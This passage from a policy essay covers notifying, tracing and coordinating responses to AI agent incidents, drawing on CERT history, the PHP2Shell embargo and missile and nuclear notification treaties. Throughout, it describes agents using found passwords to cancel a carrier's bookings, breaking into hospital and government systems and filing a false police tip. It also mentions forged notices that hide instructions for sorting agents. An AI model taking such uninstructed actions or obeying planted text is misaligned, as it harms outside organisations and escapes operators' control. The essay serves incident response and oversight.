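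The notice is also better if it separates observations from inferences. The carrier can check an observation such as "The agent logged in as dispatch2." The first notice can leave out guesses about the agent, such as "The agent mistook your bookings for ours." A later report can include them if, as Xiyue suggests, it ranks the competing explanations, gives a level of confidence and records any disagreement among the investigators.

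### Making forged notices fail

A fraudster could easily write a message telling a company that its bookings are gone and that it should ring a certain number. If notices about AI agents become common, criminals will probably send fake ones. Recipients who are wary of fakes may also ignore genuine warnings.

The simplest defence is to include something the recipient can check without trusting the sender. The carrier can look up EH-77120 in its own system and see that someone cancelled it at 09:02, even before it knows whether the broker exists. Restoring a booking that its own records show was wrongly cancelled carries little risk, so the carrier needn't wait for proof of who sent the message.

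For anything riskier, the carrier should ring back on a number it found independently, since a forger would put their own number in the notice. The broker's switchboard therefore needs a list of current references and somebody who can confirm them at night. Genuine notices should never include links or attachments or ask for a password, so that recipients learn to distrust messages that do.

Organisations that exchange notices regularly can use digital signatures. The sender signs with a secret key, and the recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key to detect any changes to the message. This works well between a developer and a government agency that have exchanged keys beforehand. It does little for the clinic, which has never heard of the broker, because a valid signature from an unknown sender shows only that the sender has a key.

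### Notices that software can read

A developer or agency that receives hundreds of notices needs to compare them. If one operator writes "used a found password" and another writes "credential misuse", software may not connect the two. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that CISA revised its cyber incident form in November 2026 to help with this. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can tell when attacks on different organisations may belong to one campaign.

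Agent incidents don't fit neatly into such a form. It covers malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. The broker could reasonably choose hacking techniques, but the false tip that a model sent to Philadelphia police through a public form fits none of these well. To count control incidents, an agency would need to add at least a question about whether anyone instructed the action.

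An operator can send a version for software along with the readable one. For the first notice above, part of it might look like this:

```
{
  "reference": "MF-0302",
  "report_type": "initial",
  "started": "2026-03-02T15:00:00Z",
  "account": "dispatch2",
  "model": "Corvid 4.1",
  "instructed": {"value": "no", "status": "estimated"},
  "continuing": {"value": "no", "status": "estimated"},
  "cause": {"value": null, "status": "unknown"}
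}
```

The "status" labels follow the earlier proposal to mark entries as known, estimated or unknown. Here, the carrier might have kept watching the account if the notice had marked the end of the activity as an estimate. When the follow-up arrives with the same reference, the recipient's software can replace the wrong entry and alert anyone who has already read it.

If the recipient uses an AI agent to sort incoming notices, someone can forge a notice that hides instructions for the agent in its text. The software should check the sender before an agent reads the message, and that agent shouldn't be able to change passwords or cancel anything by itself.

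### What to leave out

A notice can help an attacker if it gives too much detail about how the agent got in. Xiyue would divide the information by function. The public might learn that the company has suspended access, who is investigating and when the next update will come. Only people with an operational need and adequate security would see details that could be used to repeat an exploit.

For each detail, the broker can consider whether the recipient would act differently without it. The carrier needs the account name and the times, but the clinic needs neither. The notice should never include the password, since anyone who reads the email could use it. The developer needs the full record of the session, including the agent's instructions, and should get it through a secure channel. Pogorelec explains that CISA's form has similar limits. It asks for personal information only when it is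 necessary to understand the incident, and reporters submit malicious files separately, linked by the incident's ID.

Companies can abuse this discretion to hide embarrassing facts. Xiyue would therefore require a specific risk to justify each secret, and someone to review the decision later. For instance, the broker might wait to publish how the agent logged in until the carrier has changed its passwords. Confidentiality doesn't justify hiding from the carrier that an agent got in, because the carrier can't protect itself without knowing that.

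### When the victim has to find the operator

Suppose the broker hasn't noticed anything. On Monday afternoon, the carrier finds forty cancellations by "dispatch2", the account of an employee on holiday. The carrier can suspend the account, but it can't ask anyone to stop the agent, because it doesn't know whose agent made the cancellations, or even that an agent was involved.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. The ID consists of a unique string and attributes such as the company running the instance, a description of the system or a link to earlier incidents. It resembles an aircraft's tail number, which investigators use to find that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. If the carrier's login records included such an ID, the carrier could find out whom to contact.

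The ID has to be specific enough to identify a single agent instance. A hash of the model can identify a release but can't distinguish one agent on that release from another, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends IDs that separate otherwise identical copies. In the sample notices, separate IDs in the carrier's logs would have revealed the second copy straight away. An internet address is a weaker substitute because it may not reliably identify an instance, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

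*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests linking an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Not everyone should see all of this information, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to show a user's identity only to government authorities. The carrier doesn't need a customer's name if the ID includes a telephone number that somebody answers.

An ID also has to be genuine. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: someone changes an ID in transit, invents one and attributes it to a trusted company, or attaches a real ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections largely deal with the first and digital signatures with the second. Preventing the third requires a way to tie the ID to the agent's output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work among developers, who build the systems that issue credentials;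 deployers, who renew the credentials when an agent or its model changes; and cloud platforms, which bind the credentials to a trusted environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

### When the agent carries no identifier

IDs are weakest in the cases where a victim most needs them, because an agent that goes outside its limits will often use a route on which nobody arranged for it to identify itself. The broker's agent could have had a valid ID for every system it was supposed to use, but it entered the carrier's system with a person's password. The system required nothing else, and the log recorded only "dispatch2".

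The carrier could require an ID from every agent, but it would still have to tell agents from people. Chan and colleagues want services to stay open to AI systems without IDs, though they suggest that financial services could limit how fast such systems make transactions. A similar limit on cancellations would have reduced the damage here if it had also applied to human accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

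A victim may still be able to trace the agent through the developer's logs. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, start from the fact that the victim sees the agent's actions while the company hosting the model sees the account behind them, and neither can connect the two alone. Their method has four steps:

1. A trusted body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it. This could be an invented reference code in a support message.
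2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the code appears in the hosting company's logs.
3. The trusted body sends the code to the company, with a narrow time window to search.
4. The company finds the session and the account, and can then warn the operator or stop the agent.

In tests by Chocron and colleagues, exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. A dishonest operator could filter out the codes, so the researchers also developed signals based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. An operator who removes these signals also removes information the agent needs for its task.

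The method works only while the agent is still reading. The broker's agent finished with the carrier's bookings in four minutes, long before anyone could plant a code. But the carrier may not need a code. The agent had to read the forty booking references to cancel them, so they are probably already in the hosting company's logs. One reference might appear in another session by chance, but a session with all forty in the same four minutes would be hard to explain unless it belonged to the broker's agent. This would work only if the logs still exist, and the carrier might have to ask several companies because it doesn't know which model the agent used.

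This method does not work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no outside company has the logs. Victims of those agents must rely on ordinary investigation, using internet addresses, payment records and court orders.

### A channel for reports from strangers

Both methods end with a stranger contacting a company, so the company needs a channel open to people who have no account and don't know which product was involved. CISA's cyber form is a reasonable model in that anyone can submit it without signing in. But CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes to prepare, which is too long for a nurse with no dialysis supplies. A developer's form could ask what happened, when, on which system, whether it is still happening and whom to call back. A telephone line should be available for incidents that are still happening.

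The agent will often belong to one of the developer's customers. The developer can forward the complaint to that customer, or suspend the agent if the harm is ongoing, without telling the complainant who the customer is. If the customer doesn't respond by a set time, the developer should notify the affected party itself.

Some complaints will be dishonest. A competitor might file one to get an agent shut down or to find out who a developer's customers are. Chocron and colleagues propose that companies authenticate requests to search their logs, limit how many they accept and keep a record for auditors. Those checks make sense before a company reveals anything about an account, but they shouldn't delay a search of its own logs, because the carrier learns nothing until the developer replies.

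## Receiving notices and warning others: lessons from computer emergency teams

On 3 March, the government agency receives the broker's notice about the forty cancelled bookings. It must now check whether other agents have done the same thing and warn other carriers. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) have done this kind of work since 1988, and many of their practices date back to one bad week. They receive reports of computer security incidents, coordinate the response and warn others.

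### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began to spread across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. It infected about 6,000 machines, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). It destroyed no data, but it ran so many copies of itself that some machines became almost unusable.

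One warning that could have helped arrived too late. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network engineers. It gave three ways to stop the worm, including a repair for a weakness in the finger program that the people fighting the worm apparently hadn't found yet. But a mail relay on the message's route had been shut down to combat the worm, according to *A Tour of the Worm*. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) puts the delay in reaching MIT at 26 hours, although the message headers it reprints show about 50. MIT's engineers discovered the finger attack on their own at about 6 p.m. on Thursday, more than 14 hours after Sudduth had described it.

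Many sites reacted to the worm by turning off email, which Eichin and Rochlis consider a serious mistake. The worm could still get in by other routes, and a site without email couldn't receive the instructions for stopping it. Even when the network worked, some messages weren't read in time. A Berkeley researcher worked out the finger attack at about 8 a.m. on Thursday and emailed a colleague, who didn't read the message until the crisis was over.

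Sites that did get information couldn't always use it. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and struggled to tell which were reliable or who had written them, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). More than 75 people attended that meeting, six days after the worm appeared. They recommended a coordination centre that could respond at any hour, a bank of telephone lines for broadcasting warnings if the network failed, a response team, and standard procedures for checking whether a fix was genuine.

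William Scherlis, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". DARPA adopted the idea under a different name and in December 1988 announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough in-house expertise for every kind of system, so the centre's main job was to put the right experts in touch with one another and with the people affected. DeHart (1989), writing from the new centre, promised a single point of contact available 24 hours a day.

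Other organisations soon formed their own teams, which had trouble working together across languages, time zones and conventions. After another worm exposed these problems in October 1989, the teams formed an association, FIRST, in 1990. BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response* puts FIRST's membership at 442 teams from 90 countries, including most national teams. Members must publish their contact details, so a team that needs to warn another country urgently can at least look up whom to call.

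### What a team does with a notice

Handbooks for these teams, such as the *Incident Management guide* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and DCAF's *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2023), describe similar sequences of work. For a notice about an AI agent, six steps matter most.

1. Receive and acknowledge it. FIRST calls accepting reports a team's most important task. In 1988 the centre that monitored the military's network couldn't distinguish the worm from routine activity and learned of it only when outsiders got in touch. An acknowledgement matters to the sender too. If the Berkeley researcher had expected one, an hour of silence would have been a reason to telephone.

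2. Rank it. One of the first people at MIT to see the worm took it for a runaway program, stopped it and went out to dinner. Teams can also lose time on reports that turn out to be nothing. The security team for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October 2026, but worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a person reads each report, and tries to reproduce it, before the team gives a verdict.

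3. Match it with other reports. The agency gives the broker's notice a number and searches for others that mention the same model or passwords found in old emails. If the carrier has reported the same cancellations, its report should get the same number, or the agency will count one incident twice.

4. Warn those exposed. A warning should give people something to do, and the team must be ready to correct it. Berkeley's first repair for the worm's attack through email left a hole of its own, which a second message closed about five hours later. The team also needs a channel that the incident can't disable. If the agency's own mail-sorting agents run on the faulty model, it must be able to send warnings after the developer suspends that model.

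5. Coordinate the fix. Somebody has to be able to choose one. PHP's team saw the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024, but every possible repair had drawbacks, nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw, and the team decided by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the delay as "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

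6. Close it, after checking. At 6 p.m. on Friday 4 November 1988, one investigator considered the worm "pretty much eliminated". Six and a half hours later, an Army laboratory caught a live copy.

The agency should also tell the broker how the case ended, because a sender who never hears back has less reason to report the next case.

### How far a warning may travel

A sender will be more candid if it knows who else will read the message. Response teams therefore use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The sender puts a label at the top of a message to show how widely recipients may share it.

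| Label | Who may see it | Possible use in the broker's case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The session record, sent to two named engineers at the developer |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The name of the carrier's compromised account |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need it | A description of the fault for operators that use the model |
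| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public | A warning to all carriers about passwords in old emails |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public summary after the carrier has changed its passwords |

Nothing technical enforces the labels, so they work only if recipients respect them. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, a blog post by the security company Akamai, argues that respecting them matters more than breaking news. A sender can also choose too strict a label. If the agency marked its only warning RED to spare the developer embarrassment, no carrier would learn that it should change its passwords. It is usually better to write two or three versions of a warning, with little more than the action to take in the most widely shared version.

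Companies in the same industry often exchange such messages through an information sharing and analysis centre. The United States began to encourage these centres in 1998, and banks set up one of the first. A bank can report an attack to its centre, which removes the bank's name and passes the details to the other members, so competitors can warn one another without revealing their own failures.

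### How an embargo fails

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers prepare a repair, or patch, and everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date. This process is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the period of secrecy is called an embargo. The embargo is meant to let users install the patch before attackers learn about the flaw.

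PHP's embargo on a security flaw lasted ten weeks and failed in the last two days. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw, which dated from 2024, to take over web servers. OpenAI and the firm Wiz reported it independently. The patch was scheduled for release on Thursday 22 October.

Identifying numbers for two flaws began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. PHP's maintainers announced that they would release the patch a day early, at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly posted a video of the attack half an hour after that announcement. At 07:41 on Wednesday, Chainguard, a distributor that had received the patch in advance, published software containing it, which gave attackers more than six hours to study the patch before most users could get it.

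Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this on the ground that attacks had already begun, but the evidence is disputed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempts as early as 17 October. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports Lorenc relied on don't hold up, and PHP's team had found no working exploit in public. In an announcement quoted by Redmond (2026) in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, PHP had reserved the right to release early if details leaked or attacks began. Chainguard applied a similar rule by itself. An embargo agreement should therefore specify both the condition for early release and who judges whether it has been met.

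Moussouris argues that each additional party raises the odds of a leak. If every organisation in an embargo independently has a 1% chance of leaking each week, the chance that nothing leaks is 0.99 to the power *n* × *w*, for *n* organisations and *w* weeks. Over ten weeks, that is about 61% for five organisations and 13% for 20. Halving the time helps as much as halving the number of organisations, and it may be easier, since distributors need the patch in advance to be ready when the embargo ends.

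AI also makes leaks more damaging. Lorenc said that after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team used a frontier model to find the flaws that same night. In 2008, by contrast, an embargo on a flaw in the internet's address system held for 13 days after the patches shipped for anyone to examine, because working out the flaw from them took skill.

The leak hurt the quality of advice as well. In Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*| 

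the rumours come out as right about the danger and wrong about most of the remedies. The most repeated advice was to turn off a setting that mattered only for the less central of the two flaws. The stopgap that PHP's own advisory put first appeared in none of the write-ups Daubois read. When a secret breaks early, the receiving team should publish correct instructions at once, even if the patch isn't ready.

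As a precaution, governments and companies took websites offline, including more than 30 British government services, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) concludes that the world largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Some people now wonder whether the reaction was excessive, which Irei (2026) discusses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. That question is hard to settle because the shutdowns may be one reason so little happened.

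### Compulsory reports in Europe and the United States

CERTs at first relied on voluntary reports, but governments increasingly require reporting. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services to report incidents in three stages, with more detail each time. An early warning, due within 24 hours, indicates whether the incident may have a malicious cause and whether it may affect other countries. A notification, due within 72 hours, adds a first assessment of severity and any technical signs that could help others detect the same attack. The final report, due a month after the notification, covers the cause and the remedies.

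NIS2 also requires the receiver, a national team or authority, to respond to the sender, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and to give advice if the sender asks for it. This duty is worth copying for AI incidents. Services Australia took eleven days after reading OpenAI's email to contact the company, and a duty to respond would have made that delay itself a breach.

Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they hadn't fully done so.

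The United States has been slower still. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require organisations to report a cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Neither requirement applies until CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there in November.

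The law's breadth probably explains some of the delay. Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* that one security executive estimates it will cover 316,000 organisations. Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope and less work. A law requiring every operator of an AI agent to report incidents would meet the same objections, which is an argument for starting with developers and the operators whose agents can do the most damage.

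### One purpose for each report

Organisations often have to report the same incident several times. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites the US government's count of 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, 13 separate forms and ten websites. Only three of the agencies accept another agency's form. About 72,000 defence contractors that already report to the Pentagon would also have to report under CIRCIA.

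CIRCIA provides for a council to reconcile the federal requirements, and the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several EU reporting duties in November 2025. Healey argues that such efforts won't succeed until governments decide what they need each report for. The purpose should determine both the deadline and the questions on the form. For AI agents, the result might look like this:

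| What the recipient will do | When it needs the report | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Help stop an agent that is still acting | Within an hour | Who can stop it and which systems it is using |
| Warn others with the same exposure | Within a day | The model, what the agent did and how to guard against it |
| Get the developer to correct the fault | Within days | The full session record |
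| Estimate how common the fault is | Every quarter | Counts, and the number of sessions |
| Decide whether someone broke the law | Within months | A complete timeline, with evidence |

A single form for all five purposes would have to meet the shortest deadline and include every question, which is roughly what companies complain about now. It would be better for the operator to send one short notice to a shared address. Each agency could then take what it needs from the notice and ask for more later. An agency should drop any question if it can't say how it would use the answer.

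### Whether reporting reduces harm

The best evidence concerns direct warnings. In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on about 150,000 machines still exposed to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Operators who received a warning patched their machines at a rate nearly 50% higher than those who hadn't yet received one. The effect is large for an email from strangers, though the flaw was already known and the recipients had a working patch.

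The case for compulsory reports to government is more indirect, because a report helps only if the agency turns it into a warning. CISA's Chris Butera says "one organization's detection is another's protection", and the agency says it uses reports to identify campaigns and warn likely targets. CIRCIA provides no evidence yet on whether compulsory reporting would make this work better, because nobody has had to file a report under it.

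The response to the Morris worm shows that fast coordination can happen without a formal institution. Volunteers at universities and laboratories largely purged the worm within 48 hours, before any CERT existed. But those volunteers knew one another, and according to the government's post-mortem, the response depended on this "old boy network". A carrier whose bookings have vanished has no such contacts at an AI company.

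### What the AI industry has so far

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's closest equivalent to a sharing centre. Its information-sharing agreement dates from March 2025, and a pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's issue brief of May 2026, recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security.

The agreement probably doesn't cover the forty cancellations, but its category for model weaknesses might cover the tendency that caused them. A model that uses any password it finds arguably has a weakness that affects its "intended functionality". The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no examples. In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. OpenAI may also have used the private channel,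 but if so, its message apparently didn't prompt an earlier search.

The Forum wants companies to share information about near-misses mainly on a voluntary basis. It warns, probably correctly, that they will share less if doing so triggers a duty to report to government. But six companies would then hold most of the early warnings, while operators and public agencies would hear only about the incidents that followed. The Forum could reduce this problem by regularly giving an agency counts of near-misses by type, without company names.

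Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the original CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023 to handle vulnerabilities and attacks that involve AI systems. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Both focus on security, so they may not cover an agent that oversteps without an attacker or a software flaw. A full AI CERT would have to accept such cases, take reports from anyone and warn people who aren't members.

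### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

Trusted contacts, staged reports and sharing labels should transfer to AI with little change. Matching reports across operators may be even more valuable than in computer security, because many agents run on the same few models and each operator sees only its own agents.

The biggest difference is that nobody can patch an agent's behaviour the way a programmer repairs a line of code. A developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or block certain actions, but each fix may work only in some situations or cause new mistakes. Warnings about agents should therefore include steps operators can take themselves. The broker's agency could tell other operators to remove old passwords from any mailbox their agents can read, which would help even if the developer never corrects the model.

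A receiving team will also find a behaviour harder to reproduce than a software flaw. If a fault appears in one session in 100,000, the agency would need to run about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. After a correction, it would need another 300,000 clean sessions to be fairly confident that the rate had fallen. A developer whose model handles 20 million sessions a day handles 300,000 in about 22 minutes. The developer's monitors might miss the fault, but it is still much better placed than the agency to decide when a case can close, and the agency needs a right to see the results.

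An embargo hides a flaw from attackers until users can install a patch. Embargoes make less sense when an agent oversteps by itself, because there may be no attacker to hide the flaw from and no patch to wait for, so silence mostly leaves other operators exposed. Secrecy is still justified if someone could trigger the behaviour deliberately, for example by planting text in an email. Even then, PHP's experience suggests telling few people and keeping the embargo short.

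AI notices also differ in that the sender is often describing harm done by its own product. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital has several reasons to play down the break-in, while Calif had no such reason with PHP's flaw. An AI CERT should therefore collect the victim's account separately and compare it with the developer's. It could also borrow CIRCIA's protection for people who report, which stops the government from using a submitted report as evidence in an enforcement action but doesn't extend to the incident itself. Companies could then report candidly without escaping responsibility for what happened.

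Competition also makes sharing harder. A sharing centre for banks can hide which member had a problem, but the Forum has only six members, so a description of the model's tools or the date of the incident may be enough to identify the company. Its rivals could then use the news to win customers. The Forum has built legal safeguards for trade secrets and competition law, but it can't make reports anonymous in so small a group. The small number does make urgent warnings easy, since one conference call could reach all six.

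Operators, by contrast, are far too numerous for a conference call, and most have never heard of a CERT. An AI CERT would need years to build its own contact list of operators such as freight brokers and clinics. National response teams and sector sharing centres already have many of those contacts, so an AI CERT could send its warnings through them from the first day.

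## Warning other governments: lessons from missile launches and nuclear accidents

When its agent broke into the Medicare portal, OpenAI, an American company, had to work out whom to tell in the Australian government. It chose an inbox for tips from the public. Governments have long had a similar problem with missile tests, which another country may mistake for an attack, and with radiation, which drifts across borders. They have written short agreements on both, and the failures are well documented.

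### How a launch notice works

A radar crew that sees a missile rise from the sea has only minutes to decide whether it is a test. Pre-notification, a notice sent before a planned activity, is meant to let the crew know in advance. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before launching missiles beyond their own territory in the other's direction. Their *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) extended this to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction.

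The sender gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down at least 24 hours in advance. The message goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow. It remains valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender doesn't have to report a cancellation, or a postponement within those four days.

The agreement requires little detail. For a submarine launch, the sender can give the launch area as a quarter of an ocean. It also decides how large an impact area to declare, and it doesn't have to explain what the launch is for. The other side learns enough to avoid panic but not much about the missile. The duty to notify also covers launches that aren't tests. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia notified the United States before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine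 in 2024.

Other countries have copied the idea with different terms. India and Pakistan's 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* requires notice at least three days before a five-day launch window. The standard form includes only the dates and a promise that the test will keep the agreed distances from the border. Pilots and sailors get separate hazard warnings. China and Russia's 2009 agreement covers missiles with a range above 2,000 km, but only if they fly in certain directions. It also requires a second notice within 48 hours after the launch and lets each side skip a small number of notices.

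The broadest arrangement is the *International Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* of 2002, now known as the Hague Code of Conduct. It is voluntary and covers space rockets as well as missiles. Launch notices should include the vehicle's general class, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction, but the Code sets no deadline for sending them.

| Agreement | What it covers | Minimum notice | How long a notice lasts | Status in 2026 |
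|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1988 | All launches of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | 4 days | Operating between the US and Russia |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | None set | As the sender states | Operating, with 145 subscribing countries |
| India-Pakistan, 2005 | Flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 3 days | 5 days | Operating |
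| China-Russia, 2009 | Longer-range ballistic missiles in certain directions, and space rockets | 24 hours | 14 days | Operating; extended to December 2030 |

nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) described all four as operating in August 2026. "Operating" can mean different things, because governments keep most of the notices secret. Alberque and colleagues infer that the US and Russia still comply partly from the fact that neither has accused the other of stopping. Indian and Pakistani officials, by contrast, complain of missing notices. Under the Hague Code, Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States wasn't sending any. The United States started in 2010.

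Even so, the survival of the 1988 agreement is impressive. It has outlasted both the Soviet Union and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

### A letter that didn't reach the radar crew

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about the planned launches of three scientific rockets. The launches could take place on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon. The ministry listed where each stage would fall, asked the embassies to inform their governments, and said no reply was necessary.

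The largest rocket went up on 25 January, five weeks after the letter. Russia's early-warning system mistook it for a possible missile attack. The usual explanation, given by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, is that nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar technicians. An official may instead have filed the letter without noticing that this rocket would be much bigger than the 600 or so Norway had launched from the same site.

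Accounts of the danger vary widely. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects many of them, including a former CIA official's judgment that the launch was the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rates the danger at about three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the famous scene with Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase the day after. Podvig's view seems more convincing because he explains why a single missile wouldn't have set off a Russian launch. But even on his account, Norway's timely notice did not prevent the alarm.

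### A joint centre that never opened

The scare increased interest in a more ambitious system. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from both countries' early-warning systems around the clock. A Russian officer who saw an unexpected rocket could have asked an American colleague about it. A second agreement in December 2000 would have added notices before and after many more kinds of launch.

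Neither agreement took effect. Talks stalled in 2001 over funding, liability and taxes, and the new Bush administration cared more about missile defence. Russia later refused to carry out the second agreement while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. The two countries were still negotiating under President Obama but gave up after Russia violated another arms treaty.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements tend to last while broad, intrusive ones fail. The 1988 agreement and the joint centre fit this pattern well, but a narrow agreement may last partly because it requires little of its parties. The Hague Code is also fairly modest, and compliance with it has been patchy.

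### A missile nobody meant to fire

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. India's 2005 agreement with Pakistan didn't require notice of the launch, because it covers only planned flight tests and, as Arms Control Today pointed out soon after the signing, excludes cruise missiles.

India could still have called Pakistan on one of several hotlines. According to Alberque and colleagues, it didn't, and it acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders maintain that the launch was a deliberate provocation or test. An immediate call might not have convinced them that it was an accident, but waiting two days made that explanation harder to believe.

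This case is the most similar to a control incident. Nobody had ordered the launch, it affected another country, and only the owner could explain it quickly. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement handles such cases better because it requires immediate notice of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a nuclear detonation. The word "unexplained" is valuable because it means a government must give notice even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

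### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government didn't warn its neighbours. On 28 April, workers at a nuclear power station in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had come from outside the plant. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

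The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The government first reports the nature, time and exact location of the accident, then adds details such as the cause, the weather and radiation measurements as they become available.

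This threshold has two advantages over U.S. state AI laws. A government must send notice when harm is possible, even if no one has been hurt, and must send it to the countries in danger. The threshold also differs from the INES scale, which doesn't determine whom a government must tell.

The convention's weakness is that the country with the most to hide is the first to judge whether a release is significant. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no country reported an accident. French investigators traced the likely source to the region around the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant there was responsible. The amounts that reached most of Europe were too small to endanger health, so even a government that knew it was the source could have argued that the convention didn't apply.

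OpenAI made a similar judgment when it decided that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare didn't meet its criterion for disclosure. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by requiring notice of any uninstructed action inside another country's government systems, whether or not the sender considers it significant.

### Giving notice of a dangerous test

Nobody can send a pre-notification of a surprise. But most of the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests that somebody had planned, and a lab could give notice of the test. It might send something like this to a national CERT (the details are invented):

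> **Planned test of AI agents that can break into computers, 8 to 11 June 2027.** From 08:00 UTC on 8 June to 20:00 UTC on 11 June, up to 500 of our agents will attack practice servers that we own. They run on an unreleased model with its safeguards off. They should not reach anyone else's systems. If you see an attack from an IP address beginning 203.0.113, treat it as real, block it and call (415) 555-0137, day or night. The person who answers can stop every agent within five minutes. Please acknowledge this notice. We will write again when the last agent has stopped.

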